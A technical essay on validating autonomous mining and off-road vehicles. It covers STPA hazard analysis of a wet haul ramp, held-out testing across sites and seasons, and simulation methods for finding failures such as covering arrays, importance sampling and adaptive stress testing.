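ISO 34503, published in 2023, covers operational design domains for road vehicles. It provides a format for describing a domain and a hierarchy of terms, with scenery, environmental conditions and dynamic elements at the top level. Manufacturers fill in the values. A mine could use the same format and add entries that matter on its own roads, such as the load the ground can bear or the time since the road was last watered.

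Existing guidelines also pay too little attention to how people and machines work together, according to *Human Aspects of Automation and New Technology in Mining* (2024), a white paper that counts 183 installations of autonomous and semi-autonomous mining fleets up to 2022.

### A hazard analysis of a wet ramp

Mines spray their roads to keep dust down. Suppose a driver has just watered a ramp with a 10% slope, and an autonomous haul truck starts down it at 30 km/h. Its stopping distance is roughly

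$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2g(\mu - s)}$$

where $v$ is the speed, $t$ the delay between an obstacle coming into view and the brakes taking effect, $g$ the acceleration due to gravity, $\mu$ the friction between tyres and road, and $s$ the slope as a fraction. The formula assumes a gentle slope, and brakes strong enough that the tyres' grip sets the limit.

With a delay of one second and friction of 0.5 on the dry road, the truck stops in about 17 m. If watering cuts friction to 0.2, it needs about 44 m. This 60% drop in friction quadruples the braking part of the distance because the slope subtracts 0.1 from both values, leaving 0.4 and 0.1. At half the speed, the truck would stop in 13 m on the wet ramp. If friction falls to 0.1, it cannot stop at any speed, so lowering the speed limit is not enough on its own.

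System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), developed by the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, treats accidents as failures of control and can find hazards even when every part of a system works as designed. The analyst first lists the losses to prevent, such as a death or a wrecked truck, and the states that could lead to them, such as a truck being unable to stop within the clear distance ahead or stay on its path. The analyst then diagrams who or what controls each part of the system and what information returns to each controller.

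On this imaginary site, control room staff tell the water truck's driver which roads to spray. Fleet software stores a speed limit for each section of road, and the haul truck's controller uses the brakes to keep to that limit. The software receives every vehicle's position and speed, but it receives no report of which sections are wet.

For each control action, the analyst then asks whether it would be dangerous if nobody gave it, or if someone gave it wrongly, too early, too late, in the wrong order or for the wrong length of time. Each dangerous variant gets a possible cause, a constraint to prevent it and a test:

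| Control action | Unsafe variant | Possible cause | Constraint | Test case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fleet software lowers the ramp's speed limit | Not given after watering | The water truck reports its position but not whether it is spraying | The spray valve reports its state; if the report is missing, the ramp closes | Spray the ramp and block the report; no truck may enter |
| Fleet software restores the normal limit | Given too early | A drying timer set on hot afternoons runs out on a cold, shaded morning | A test vehicle must brake on the ramp before it reopens | Water the shaded ramp at dawn and let the timer run out |
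| Truck controller applies the brakes | Given too late | The controller calculates the braking point from dry friction | The controller uses a wet value on every marked section | Place a dummy obstacle at the shortest permitted distance, with the truck empty and then full |
| Truck controller applies the brakes | Too much force for too long | The wheels lock and the truck stops responding to steering | The controller eases the brakes when a wheel slips | Brake on progressively wetter ground with room to run off |
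| Control room orders watering | Given while a truck is descending | The screen for water trucks does not show the haul trucks' routes | The software refuses the order until the ramp is clear | Order watering with a truck halfway down |

In the case of the missing speed limit, the water truck suppresses the dust, the haul truck obeys the limit it received, and the brakes work. The accident happens because no part of the system was responsible for supplying the missing information. Engineers can meet the constraint by putting a sensor on the spray valve, and the test checks what happens when the sensor's message fails to arrive.

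The table is still incomplete, because rain, a burst pipe or an overfilled water truck can wet the ramp without any valve opening. Autonomous trucks have lost grip on wet haul roads in service, so an analyst should ask how else a ramp could become wet. By braking briefly at the top of the ramp, the truck could estimate grip for itself, whatever the source of the water, but only for the ground under its tyres at that moment.

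### Comparison with other methods

Failure mode and effects analysis begins with a list of components. For each one, analysts write down how it can fail, what would cause the failure and what would follow. The version known as FMECA adds a ranking by severity and likelihood. On the ramp, the analysis would readily identify a leaking brake line or a spray valve that sticks open. It would be less likely to identify the missing report of a wet road, because no component is meant to make that report, so the worksheet has no row for its failure.

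Hassall, Seligmann and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting Human-System Interaction Risks Associated with Autonomous Systems in Mining*, had mining staff try both methods and two others, preliminary hazard analysis (HAZID) and Strategies Analysis for Enhancing Resilience (SAfER). HAZID is a guided discussion of what could go wrong. In SAfER, participants consider what people might do in a situation, including guessing, copying others or skipping a step. They held three one-day workshops, on autonomous haulage, underground longwall mining and remotely operated processing plants, with eight or nine industry participants in each.

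As Hassall, Seligmann and colleagues report in *Human-system integration risk assessment for automation in mining*, the full account of the project, the average ratings on a five-point scale were close:

| Method | Ease of learning | Overall effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| HAZID | 3.78 | 3.78 |
| FMECA | 3.63 | 3.70 |
| SAfER | 3.50 | 3.96 |
| STPA | 3.25 | 3.83 |

The researchers concluded that no method was significantly more effective than the others. Participants found HAZID familiar and suited to a broad survey. They had trouble applying FMECA to interactions between people and machines, although it suited equipment failures. STPA helped them examine the control system, and several liked drawing the control diagram together.

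These ratings are weak evidence about how many hazards each method finds. They are opinions from a small group of volunteers, and the researchers did not collect the post-workshop survey from the haulage group. Participants spent about 75 minutes on each method. They always used the methods in the same order, with HAZID first and STPA last, so they could draw on earlier discussion when using the later methods. None of the workshops completed the SAfER analysis.

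The haulage worksheets are more informative about the wet ramp than the ratings are. The HAZID sheet lists "slippery ground conditions" as one of eleven causes of a collision with a manned vehicle. The SAfER sheet lists road conditions, and whether the truck's speed suits them, as things to monitor. Neither the FMECA sheet nor the STPA sheet mentions a wet road. The STPA group analysed other control actions, such as creating a loading bay and pausing a truck before approaching it. STPA could have exposed the danger, as it does in the worked example, but only if someone had chosen to analyse the speed limit or the brakes.

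Other comparisons favour STPA more clearly, but their settings are further from mining. McCormack and Read, in *Using systems thinking-based risk assessment methods to assess hazardous manual tasks*, compared four systems-based methods with a benchmark analysis. STPA found the largest share of the benchmark risks and had the second-lowest rate of false alarms, but a different analyst applied each method, so differences in skill may partly explain the result. *Testing the reliability and validity of risk assessment methods in Human Factors* (2022) compared three methods and found that STPA identified the most risks, though a long list can include many entries that do not matter.

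Hassall and colleagues suggest combining methods, which seems the better choice for a new autonomous system. A team would draw the STPA control diagram, take each control action from it, and rate the failures, causes and effects as in FMECA. A revised SAfER would cover the decisions people make. For systems already in operation, HAZID could replace the combined STPA and FMECA step. Hassall and colleagues have not yet tested this combination.

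### Hazards that analysts do not think of

All these methods depend on people to identify hazards in response to prompts. Participants told Hassall and colleagues that HAZID relies on past experience, which makes it harder to use on a new system. STPA's prompts are more systematic, but someone still has to realize that the drying timer will be wrong on a cold morning.

Operators can supply details that designers would struggle to guess. According to notes from the haulage workshop that Hassall and colleagues documented, after a controller overrides a stop, the truck travels some distance before its detection systems are fully working again. Drivers may infer a truck's route from old wheel marks, although the software can change the route at any time. The area locked against trucks is visible on a vehicle's screen but not on the ground, so someone on foot can walk out of it without noticing.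 These examples are reasonable evidence that operators' knowledge adds hazards to the list, though nobody measured how many of them a group of designers would have missed.

The team can use incident records to add events to the list, including some it would have called unlikely. It can also check a finished list by seeing whether it covers each past incident at similar sites. However, records from manned trucks can omit hazards that drivers handled well. A driver who feels the back of the truck slide will usually slow down and not report it, but the same hazard may cause an incident once the truck has no driver.

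A language model can suggest causes for each unsafe control action far faster than a workshop can, and it may draw on accidents in industries where no participant has worked. Its suggestions may also be irrelevant to the site or physically impossible, and an engineer has to spend time checking each one. The comparisons of methods described above all relied on human analysts, so they offer no evidence that a model finds hazards that people miss. To test this, researchers could give the model descriptions of systems as they stood before known accidents, then count how often its suggestions include the real cause and how many are false alarms. The accident reports would have to be absent from the model's training data.

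Two groups working separately can get a rough idea of how much is missing. Suppose one lists 40 hazards, the other lists 30, and 20 appear on both lists. If the groups had found hazards independently, and every hazard had been equally easy to find, the estimated total would be

$$\frac{40 \times 30}{20} = 60$$

Together the two groups have listed 50 hazards, which leaves about ten that neither found. The true number of missed hazards is probably higher, because engineers with similar training tend to think of and overlook the same hazards.

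## Measuring how far performance falls in new conditions

A hazard list names conditions in which a machine might fail, such as fog or a snow-covered road. To measure how much worse the machine performs in them, a team needs to keep data from those conditions out of training and use it for testing. The usual way of splitting recordings into training and test sets does not do this, and it can hide most of the drop in performance.

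### Holding out whole sites and seasons

Suppose a truck drives at 30 km/h and records ten images a second. Consecutive images are about 0.8 m apart and look almost identical. If software assigns a random 80% of them to training and the rest to testing, about 4% of test images (0.2²) will have both neighbours in the test set. The other 96% will have at least one near-copy in the training set, so a network can score well by memorising the road.

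Teams should instead hold out every image from a whole site, season, type of weather or machine:

| Held out | Question the test answers | An easy way to spoil it |
|---|---|---|
| Site | Will the network work at a quarry where nobody has recorded? | Training and test routes share a stretch of road |
| Season | Will a network trained from April to October work in January? | The October recordings include early snow |
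| Weather type | Will it work in fog after training in clear air? | Someone labelled misty mornings "clear" |
| Machine | Will it work on a truck with a different camera? | That truck only ever drove at one site |

In the last row, the team could not tell whether a low score came from the camera or the site. To isolate one factor, the team should keep the others fixed, for example by driving the same route with the same truck in summer and winter.

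The difference between the two kinds of split can be large. *Aerial Person Detection under Edge Constraints* (2026) tested software that looks for people in drone images. On a dataset's published split, which has images from the same blocks of footage on both sides, the detector found 32.7% of the people. With whole blocks held out, it found 12.3% and raised more false alarms. The authors call the comparison exploratory because they had chosen part of the detector using images from some of the held-out blocks. The drop therefore does not isolate the effect of shared footage. On a second dataset, where they had already held out locations, duplicate images changed the results by less than one percentage point.

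The drop in accuracy can also be small. In *Crop Yield Prediction for Punjab, Pakistan* (2026), a leaf-disease classifier correctly classified all 800 near-duplicates of its training images and 96.4% of 336 diseased leaves absent from those images. A team can't tell in advance how large the drop will be, so it has to run the stricter test on new examples.

Test data can also leak into a system through tuning. If engineers pick the best of twenty versions by their scores on the winter recordings, those recordings are no longer an independent test of winter performance. The team needs one set of unfamiliar conditions for choosing between versions and another that it uses only for the final test.

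Counting images exaggerates how much evidence a test provides. Suppose a team has recordings from five quarries and trains five networks, leaving out a different quarry each time. The error rates at the missing quarries are 3%, 4%, 4%, 5% and 24%. The average is 8%, with a standard error of

$$\frac{s}{\sqrt{G}} = \frac{9.0}{\sqrt{5}} \approx 4 \text{ percentage points}$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation between quarries and $G$ is their number. Ten times as many images from the same five quarries would barely reduce that uncertainty. The team should also report the 24%, since a customer with a similar quarry will get something close to it.

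### A year in a subarctic forest

In *One year in a forest*, Boxan, Lauzon and colleagues (2026) took a half-tonne robot around six routes in a boreal forest in Quebec, repeating each one nine to twelve times over a year, and recorded 64 km of data. The routes ranged from a 300 m paved loop to 2.2 km of forest road and quarry. Temperatures ran from −34 °C to 25 °C, and open areas of the site get more than a metre of snow.

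The researchers compared nine methods of mapping and odometry, which is estimating how far and in which direction a machine has moved from its own sensors. The simplest method counted wheel rotations and took the robot's orientation from inertial sensors, which measure rotation and acceleration. Three others relied mainly on lidar, three on a stereo camera and two on radar. Most of these build a map as the robot moves and use it to correct the estimated position, which is called simultaneous localisation and mapping (SLAM).

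To measure drift, Boxan and colleagues cut each drive into overlapping windows whose ends lay 100 to 300 m apart. They lined up the estimated path with the true one using the second half of the previous window, then measured how far apart the two paths were at the end of the current window:

$$\text{error} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\lVert \mathbf{q}_i-\hat{\mathbf{p}}_i\rVert}{d_i}$$

Here $\mathbf{q}_i$ is the true position at the end of window $i$, from satellite receivers on the robot, $\hat{\mathbf{p}}_i$ is the estimated position, and $d_i$ is the straight-line distance between the ends of the window.

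The wheel and inertial baseline drifted by 3.6% on average, or about 11 m over 300 m. Drift was lowest on the paved loop and highest, at 5.6% and 5.4%, on the two routes with the most off-trail driving, where the wheels slipped on steep ground. Lidar methods did better than the baseline on most routes. Most camera and radar methods did worse, even though their sensors collect far more information about the surroundings.

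| Method | Main sensor | Average error in the forest | Error published elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel and inertial baseline | Wheel encoders, inertial sensors | 3.6% | 1.0% for a similar method on a drifting car |
| KISS-ICP | Lidar | Under 1% | 0.61% on roads |
| 2Fast-2Lamaa | Lidar | 1.4% | 0.3% on roads |
| cuVSLAM | Stereo camera | 8.7% | 0.29% on a small drone indoors |
| ORORA | Radar | 13% | 4.05% on roads |

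cuVSLAM's error was thirty times the figure that its own authors report, but the forest does not account for all of that. The robots, cameras, distances and error formulas also differed. Boxan and colleagues kept each method's original settings, and tried others only if it failed on the easiest route. A company deploying one of these methods would tune it for its own camera and terrain. The results are good evidence that a published score does not carry over to a new machine in a forest, and much weaker evidence about how well a carefully tuned camera system could do there.

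The averages also leave out runs in which a method stopped before the end. Radar Teach and Repeat, which follows a previously driven route, stopped early on 17% of runs. Many of those failures happened at one creek crossing, where the robot pitched downhill and its radar scanned the ground on one side and the sky on the other. A method that stops early on the hardest runs can have a better average than one that finishes them with large errors, so a team should report the failure rate alongside the average error.

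#### False place matches

A robot that recognises a place it has visited can correct the drift it has built up since. With these corrections, the average error of ORB-SLAM3, a camera-based method, fell from 22 percentage points above the baseline to half a point above it.

The same idea raised the average error of the radar system Navtech-Radar-SLAM by 44 percentage points across the six routes. On the five routes other than the paved loop, the system accepted 9,860 place matches, where Boxan and colleagues expected about 60. Nearly all were false, because different stretches of boreal forest road look much alike in coarse two-dimensional radar scans. The software used a fixed threshold to accept matches, and each false match distorted the map. DROID-SLAM, another camera method, accepted even more false matches, but it gives each one a confidence weight, and its average error rose by only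 about one percentage point.

Place recognition was poor in every season, so winter can't be the cause. A test held only in winter would have invited that mistake.

#### The effect of snow

For the seasonal comparison, the researchers used much shorter windows of 10 m and compared only the lengths of the estimated and true paths, ignoring errors in direction. The baseline's median error was below 0.9% in summer and 1.8% in both autumn and winter. WILN, a lidar method, stayed below 0.6% all year. Its lidar could pick up the tops of trees, which change little between seasons, as well as the ground nearby.

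Snow removed the ground detail that the camera methods rely on. These methods track small distinctive points from one image to the next, and the nearby points in the lower half of the image matter most for judging distance. ORB-SLAM3 found 56% of its points there in summer but only 1.8% in winter. For cuVSLAM, the share fell from 74.5% to 0.8%, and its distance error exceeded 7% in winter images with fewer than 50 such points. The loss was smaller on ploughed roads. A rear-facing camera also kept more of its points because the robot's fresh tracks were in view.

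Boxan and colleagues conclude that lidar and radar are robust to the seasons, though the evidence is better for lidar. They counted a seasonal difference as significant if one season's median error lay outside the middle half of the other season's errors. By that test, a method with widely scattered errors can appear robust even if snow affects it. The robot also ran on tracks from January to March and on wheels for the rest of the year, so comparing winter with other seasons also means comparing tracks with wheels.

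A harder test for the same sensors was to locate the robot on a map from another season. The researchers made maps from drives in June, October and January, then tested them with recordings from August, November and March. 2Fast-2Lamaa was the most reliable, although two winter combinations had errors above 2%. WILN's error reached 44.5% when it used winter data on a summer map. Radar lost the robot's position at or near the start whenever winter data was involved, ORB-SLAM3 lost track within 100 m, and cuVSLAM could start only on the drive that had produced the map.

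In a live trial in March, lidar localisation failed on a route the robot had learned 113 days earlier, because ploughing had since built snowbanks up to 3 m high. The team got it working again by discarding every lidar return lower than 1.5 m above the sensor, which left trees and other tall objects. The fix requires a lidar whose field of view reaches that high.

Snow depth was a poor guide to whether the robot could move. The robot crossed 40 cm of fresh snow in November without trouble, then spun its wheels in a similar depth of wet snow in April. An operating limit based on depth alone would have given the same result on both days.

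### Terrain and weeds at unseen sites

Besides its position, a machine must identify which ground it can cross. Hwang and colleagues tested terrain labelling at new sites by training networks on three off-road image datasets and testing them on three others. They measured mean intersection over union (mIoU). For each type of terrain, intersection over union is the number of pixels that both the network and the human labeller assign to that type, divided by the number that either assigns to it. The mIoU is the average over the types.

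SegFormer, a standard network, scored highest of seven methods on new images from the training datasets (82.7%) but lowest on TAS, one of the unseen datasets (40.0%). Choosing a method by its score in familiar conditions would therefore have meant choosing the worst of the seven for TAS. DeepLabv3+, which scored less than one point below SegFormer on the new images from the training datasets, scored 53.6% on TAS.

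Some of the fall in performance may come from the labels. The unseen datasets have simpler categories and lower-quality labels than the training datasets, and the researchers had to map all the datasets onto the same eight types. The test can't separate the effects of a new place, a new camera and new labellers.

*OT-Drive* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead divides its data by combinations of conditions. Its test set of "unknown" scenes contains only combinations of weather, time of day and road type that are missing from the training data, even if each condition appears there separately. This directly tests whether a network can handle new combinations of familiar conditions.

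OT-Drive uses a model pre-trained on images and text to estimate the probability of each kind of weather $W$, time of day $D$ and road type $R$ in an image $I$. It then multiplies them:

$$P(W,D,R\mid I) \approx P(W\mid I)\,P(D\mid I)\,P(R\mid I)$$

The system can therefore give a high probability to a snowy gravel road at night without having trained on one. It uses these probabilities to weight stored text descriptions of possible scenes, and the weighted description helps it label each pixel as traversable or not. A second component aligns image and surface-slope features with the description using optimal transport, a mathematical method for matching two distributions at the lowest total cost.

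The researchers compared it with two networks that combine camera and lidar data, OFF-Net and M2F2-Net, and with ROD, which uses only a camera. These are the mIoU scores on two datasets, ORFD and ORAD-3D:

| Method | ORFD, known | ORFD, unknown | ORAD-3D, known | ORAD-3D, unknown | Trained on ORFD, tested on unknown ORAD-3D scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OFF-Net | 92.3% | 68.4% | 88.3% | 85.8% | 72.9% |
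| M2F2-Net | 91.3% | 69.0% | 89.6% | 86.7% | 75.8% |
| ROD | 93.7% | 88.8% | 77.3% | 69.4% | 75.7% |
| OT-Drive | 95.4% | 95.2% | 90.9% | 89.9% | 89.8% |

OT-Drive had the best score in every column and lost about one point or less on unknown combinations. That supports the argument that a network does not need an example of every combination. But the unknown test sets contain only two scenes from ORFD and four from ORAD-3D. The roughly 700 ORFD images all show the same two places, so adding a third could change the result a good deal.

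The baseline results show how unstable such comparisons are. ROD's performance fell far less than that of the other two on ORFD, but far more on ORAD-3D. ROD also did better on unknown ORAD-3D scenes after training on ORFD than after training on ORAD-3D, which has nearly five times as many training images. Something other than the novelty of the scenes must have affected its scores, perhaps the training settings.

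Most of OT-Drive's gain came from the scene descriptions. Adding them to a plain version raised the score on unknown ORFD scenes from 73.1% to 94.1%, while optimal transport added less than 0.1 points. The system has a fixed list of weather types, times and roads, and the experiments do not test conditions outside that list, such as smoke from a forest fire.

Weed detectors for farm machines have a similar problem. *A Multi-Dataset Benchmark of YOLO-Based Weed Detection in Precision Agriculture* (2026) merged all the species into a single class, "weed", then trained detectors on one dataset and tested them on others without further training. The best score on familiar data was 0.892 out of 1, on a measure that penalises missed weeds, false alarms and badly placed boxes. Scores on other datasets were substantially lower, and training on dataset A and testing on B could work well even when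 the reverse worked badly. A company therefore can't treat success on one new dataset as proof that its detector will work well on others.

*WeedsGalore* (2025) tested on a different maize field in a different year. Weeds had completely taken over 12 of the field's 24 patches, and the paper describes full weed cover as a common case of failure. A normally weeded test field would not have exposed this failure.

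### Large pre-trained models off-road

*Improving Zero-shot 3D Semantic Mapping in Offroad with Geometric Priors* (2026) explains that many large pre-trained vision models can run "zero-shot", meaning without training on data from the place where they will work.

Pre-training alone did not prevent the losses in the terrain experiments. All of Hwang and colleagues' comparison networks started from weights pre-trained on ImageNet, a large collection of general photographs. The plain version of OT-Drive, which apparently kept the same pre-trained image model as the full system, still lost 19 points on unknown ORFD scenes. Using what the model had learned about language to describe the scene seems to be what helped.

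In *Advancing Off-Road Autonomous Driving*, which introduced ORAD-3D, Min, Mei and colleagues (2025) gave off-road images to Qwen2.5-VL, a general model that takes images and text, and asked it to predict the vehicle's path over the next three seconds. Used zero-shot, it failed 82.6% of the time. OpenEMMA and LightEMMA, two systems that build a driving procedure around such models, failed 57.6% and 55.6% of the time. For all three, the predicted path was on average between 2.1 and 2.4 m from the path the human driver took.

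Those failure rates are hard to interpret. Min and colleagues do not define failure, so it could mean a dangerous path or just an answer in the wrong format. Their distance measure also penalises a safe path that differs from the driver's. Much stronger models have come out since Qwen2.5-VL's release in early 2025, so the 83% is a poor estimate of what a current model would do. The gap between the three systems is more useful, since it suggests that the procedure around a model can greatly affect performance.

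Model rankings can also change between tests on one dataset. In the same paper, ROD scored 70.3% on ORAD-3D, the highest of the three baselines, with labels that distinguish safe road from puddles, rocks and boundary zones. It came last in Zhao and colleagues' test on that dataset, which used two labels and a different split. A release team should therefore test candidate models with the labels that its own planner will use.

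### Ways to reduce the loss

#### Augmentation

Augmentation means altering training data so that the network meets more variety. Hwang and colleagues altered what they call style, the average and spread of each feature inside the network, which roughly capture the overall look of an image. If $F$ is a feature with mean $\mu_s$ and standard deviation $\sigma_s$, they replaced it with

$$F' = \sigma_g\,\frac{F-\mu_s}{\sigma_s} + \mu_g$$

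where $\mu_g$ and $\sigma_g$ come from a model of the styles in ImageNet photographs. The spatial layout stays the same, so the original labels still apply. They also trained the network to keep its response to natural textures such as soil and rock stable while the style changed.

With both steps, SegFormer's average score on the three unseen datasets rose from 38.2% to 52.1%, while its score on familiar data fell by 1.1 points. On artificially corrupted images, its score rose from 56.3% to 69.6%. Random styles gave a smaller gain than realistic ones. On one unseen dataset, YCOR, the score rose only from 34.4% to 40.1%, which is still too low to rely on for driving. Restyling training images does not add kinds of obstacles that were missing from them.

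#### Domain adaptation

Domain adaptation uses data from the new conditions, often unlabelled, to adjust a network trained elsewhere. A simple version recalculates the averages and spreads the network uses to normalise its features, so that they match the new site. Hwang and colleagues say this works well when data from the new site is available, but they rule it out for off-road navigation because they assume there will be none.

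Neither Hwang and colleagues nor Zhao and colleagues gave their networks any images from the test conditions. That restriction suits a rescue robot better than a mine, which can record its own roads for a week before any truck drives itself. Their scores therefore don't show how much a week of recording would improve performance. To measure this, a mine could adapt the network with images from some of its roads and test it on the others.

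Matching a feature's average at a new site to its average at the training sites can cause errors if the new site has a different mix of terrain. Suppose a feature that responds to standing water averages 0.2 at the training sites and 0.5 at a flooded site, with a standard deviation of 0.1 at both. Before adaptation, a puddle that scores 0.5 is three standard deviations above the training average. Adaptation shifts that score to the average, so the network may label the puddle as ordinary ground.

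#### Online self-supervised learning

A machine can also keep learning while it works. *Online-Adaptive Self-Supervised Learning with Visual Foundation Models for Autonomous Off-Road Driving* (Sivaprakasam, 2024) describes an all-terrain vehicle that labels each patch of ground with the roughness it measures while driving over it. The software pairs each measurement with the vehicle's speed and image features from DINOv2, a large pre-trained vision model. It then predicts the roughness of the ground ahead, giving most weight to earlier patches that looked similar and were crossed at a similar speed.

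In a small test of three laps on one course, the safety driver intervened three times, compared with seven for the best baseline, a system trained in advance on human driving. The driver intervened once on the first lap, not at all on the second and twice on the third, which shows no steady improvement. The share of time above the chosen roughness limit fell from 45% on the first lap to 35% on the third, but the vehicle also slowed from 4.3 to 3.8 m/s, and driving slower makes the ride smoother. Three other baselines did worse, but the team had to evaluate them by replaying recorded sensor data.

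This kind of learning could help on a clay track that looks dry but is wet underneath, because the software can use wheel slip measured today to predict slip on the next patch that looks the same. But the vehicle has to drive onto the first soft patch to get that measurement.

Because the system learns from its own experience, it can't learn about objects it must never touch. It had never hit a tree, so Sivaprakasam's team labelled one by hand and kept that example in memory with a high cost. The system needed a separate check for unfamiliar objects to handle tires and debris.

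If the software keeps only the most recent examples, an hour on a smooth road can also erase what it learned about rocks, so the team wrote a rule to keep a varied set. A release team has to decide what it is approving, because the software's predictions will change between Monday and Friday. The release team could test the software on a fixed set of difficult recordings each night and restore an earlier version if the scores fall.

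## Searching for failures in simulation

Recordings are limited as tests because nothing in them responds to the machine. If new software brakes a second later than the old version, the video still shows the view from a truck that braked earlier. A simulator calculates what the machine would sense after each action, so a team can test situations that nobody has recorded, including ones too dangerous to stage. The team still has to choose which situations to run. Some methods fix the list in advance, while others use the result of each run to pick the next.

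### Covering arrays

When only a few factors vary, a team can simulate every combination. In *Measuring the Influence of Environmental Factors on Obstacle Detection and Avoidance*, Carruth, Goodin and colleagues simulated an off-road vehicle steering around a box. They ran each combination of three path planners, six speeds, two surfaces and nine box widths 100 times, for a total of 32,400 runs. Two of the planners hit the box far more often at low speed than at high speed, which a team would have missed if it had assumed that faster driving is always riskier. The box stood in the middle of the lane, so left and right were equally good, and the planners didn't pick a side until it was too late.

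Twelve factors at five levels would need 244 million runs, but a failure may require only two conditions to coincide, such as thick dust and a low sun. There are far fewer pairs of values:

$$\binom{12}{2}\times 5^2 = 66 \times 25 = 1{,}650$$

Each run sets all twelve factors, so it covers 66 pairs of values at once, and a covering array can include every pair in 45 runs.

To build it, we number the levels 0 to 4 and choose $a$ and $b$ from these numbers, allowing them to be equal. We set the first six factors to the remainders of $a$, $b$, $a+b$, $a+2b$, $a+3b$ and $a+4b$ after division by 5. The levels of any two of these factors determine $a$ and $b$, so the 25 choices of $a$ and $b$ produce every pair of levels exactly once. Factors 7 to 12 copy factors 1 to 6. The only pairs still missing are those in which a factor and its copy have different levels. Twenty more runs supply them, one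 for each way to set factors 1 to 6 all to one level and factors 7 to 12 all to another.

If thick dust and a low sun always blind the truck, at least one of the 45 runs will fail. If they blind it only three times in ten, a single run will probably miss the problem. The runs can also miss failures that need three conditions, because they cover at most 9,900 of the 27,500 triples of values. The software that builds the array also has to leave out pairs that can't occur.

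A claim of full coverage does not always mean that every combination of conditions was tested. In *Safety-Centered Scenario Generation for Autonomous Vehicles*, Chandra Shekar and Arab (2025) varied five parameters, such as vehicle speed and approach angle, and reported 100% coverage from more than 1,000 simulated road scenarios. Their index counts the values of each parameter separately, so nine well-chosen runs could score 100%, although the parameters have 485 pairs of values and 15,120 full combinations. They also reported testing 87% of the combinations they considered critical, which is the more useful figure.

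### Random sampling and importance sampling

A covering array gives rare and common conditions equal attention, so the share of its runs that fail is not a failure rate. To estimate a rate, a team can draw the conditions of each run at random, with the frequencies it expects at the site. If the true failure probability is $P$, the share of $n$ runs that fail has a relative standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-P}{nP}}$$

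Estimating a failure probability of one in a million with an error of 10% takes about 100 million runs. In *ROBOVAST*, Pasch, Wiest and colleagues (2026) ran roughly 110,000 short simulations of an indoor robot in about seven hours on a cluster with up to 1,920 processors. At that speed, 100 million runs would take about nine months.

Importance sampling makes dangerous conditions more common in the simulation, then corrects for having done so. Let $p(x)$ be the probability of conditions $x$ at the site and $q(x)$ their probability in the simulation. The estimate is

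$$\hat P = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[\text{run } i \text{ fails}]\;\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}$$

where the bracket counts 1 for a failed run and 0 otherwise. A failure under conditions that the simulation made 1,000 times too common therefore counts as a thousandth of a failure.

In an idealised case, suppose a truck fails only when six independent conditions coincide, and each is present one time in ten: a wet ramp, a full load, thick dust, a low sun, a dirty lens and a vehicle parked past the bend. Together they have a probability of one in a million. The team forces the first five to be present in every run and leaves the sixth to chance. One run in ten now fails, and each failure has a weight of $0.1^5$, or 1 in 100,000. The number of runs needed for a 10% error falls to

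$$n = \frac{1-0.1}{0.1\times 0.1^2} = 900$$

About 90 of them will fail, which gives an estimate of $(90/900)\times 0.00001$, or one in a million.

The saving depends on knowing five of the six causes. Suppose there is a second failure, just as likely, that happens only on dry ramps. None of the 900 runs has a dry ramp, so the estimate stays near one in a million although the true rate is two in a million, and the calculated error is still 10%. Drawing a tenth of the runs from ordinary conditions removes the bias in principle, because it gives every possible situation some chance of appearing. But 90 ordinary runs will almost never include a one-in-a-million event.

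The team also needs to know $p(x)$. Outdoor conditions are often linked. For example, dry evenings bring both dust and a low sun. If the two coincide three times as often as the team assumed, its estimate will be a third of the true value, and adding more runs won't correct it.

### Adaptive stress testing and Bayesian optimisation

When nobody knows where the failures lie, a program can search for them. In adaptive stress testing, it chooses disturbances moment by moment while a run is in progress. Do, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SPHINX*, trace how researchers used this approach to look for likely failures of self-driving cars. Bayesian optimisation chooses the settings of a whole run in advance. For a haul truck approaching a parked vehicle, the two could look like this:

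| | Adaptive stress testing | Bayesian optimisation |
|---|---|---|
| State | Positions and speeds, dust density, time left in the run | All settings tried so far and their results |
| Action | Each second, add a gust of dust, a slippery patch or lidar noise | Choose the slope, grip, dust and obstacle position for the next run |
| Reward | Higher for more probable disturbances; a penalty if the run ends without a collision | Higher for a smaller gap between the truck and the vehicle |
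| Stopping rule | A run ends at a collision or after 60 seconds; the search ends when its budget runs out | A fixed number of runs, or no untested setting looks likely to give a much smaller gap |

An adaptive stress test begins with the truck at the top of the ramp. The search program picks a disturbance $a_t$, the simulator advances by one second, and the truck's own software reacts as it normally would. This repeats until the run ends. With $s_t$ for the state, the total reward is

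$$R = \sum_t \ln p(a_t \mid s_t) - \text{penalty}$$

The penalty is zero for a collision. Otherwise it is a large constant plus an amount that grows with the smallest gap, so near misses score better than wide ones. The program then changes its choices to favour sequences with higher totals, using either reinforcement learning or tree search, which extends sequences that have scored well and occasionally tries others.

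Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying probabilities, so the best-scoring collision is the one with the most probable sequence of disturbances. In a 20-step run where each ordinary step has probability 0.9, a collision that needs one gust with probability 0.001 is about 2,100 times as likely as one that needs five disturbances with probability 0.05 each. The search should therefore report the single-gust collision first, and that is usually the failure most worth fixing.

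Bayesian optimisation starts with a few dozen runs and fits a statistical model to them. For any untested settings $x$, the model predicts the smallest gap, $\mu(x)$, and how uncertain that prediction is, $\sigma(x)$. One common rule is to run the settings with the lowest value of

$$\mu(x) - 2\sigma(x)$$

Suppose the model predicts a gap of 3 m, with a standard deviation of 0.5 m, for one set of conditions, and 5 m, with a standard deviation of 2 m, for another. The rule picks the second, because the gap there could plausibly be as small as 1 m (two standard deviations below the prediction), compared with 2 m for the first. After the run, the program updates the model and repeats the step. This method suits slow simulators, but it becomes harder with a dozen factors or more, because a few hundred runs leave most combinations of conditions untested.

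Both methods depend on the score. A search that rewards small gaps will keep returning to a truck that parks half a metre from a loading wall every shift. Do and colleagues point out that quite different weaknesses can lead to the same collision, that a search can exploit loopholes in the simulator, and that it can settle on one narrow family of failures. It might return fifty versions of the same crash with the parked vehicle moved slightly each time. They were promoting an alternative, but their objections are sound. A team can reduce the repetition by penalising settings that resemble a failure already found.

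#### Finding failures and estimating their frequency

A search program selects runs for their chance of failing, so 300 collisions in 1,000 runs do not mean the truck's failure rate is 30%. The probability from adaptive stress testing cannot be used as the failure rate either, because it applies to one exact sequence of disturbances, and thousands of others may lead to the same crash.

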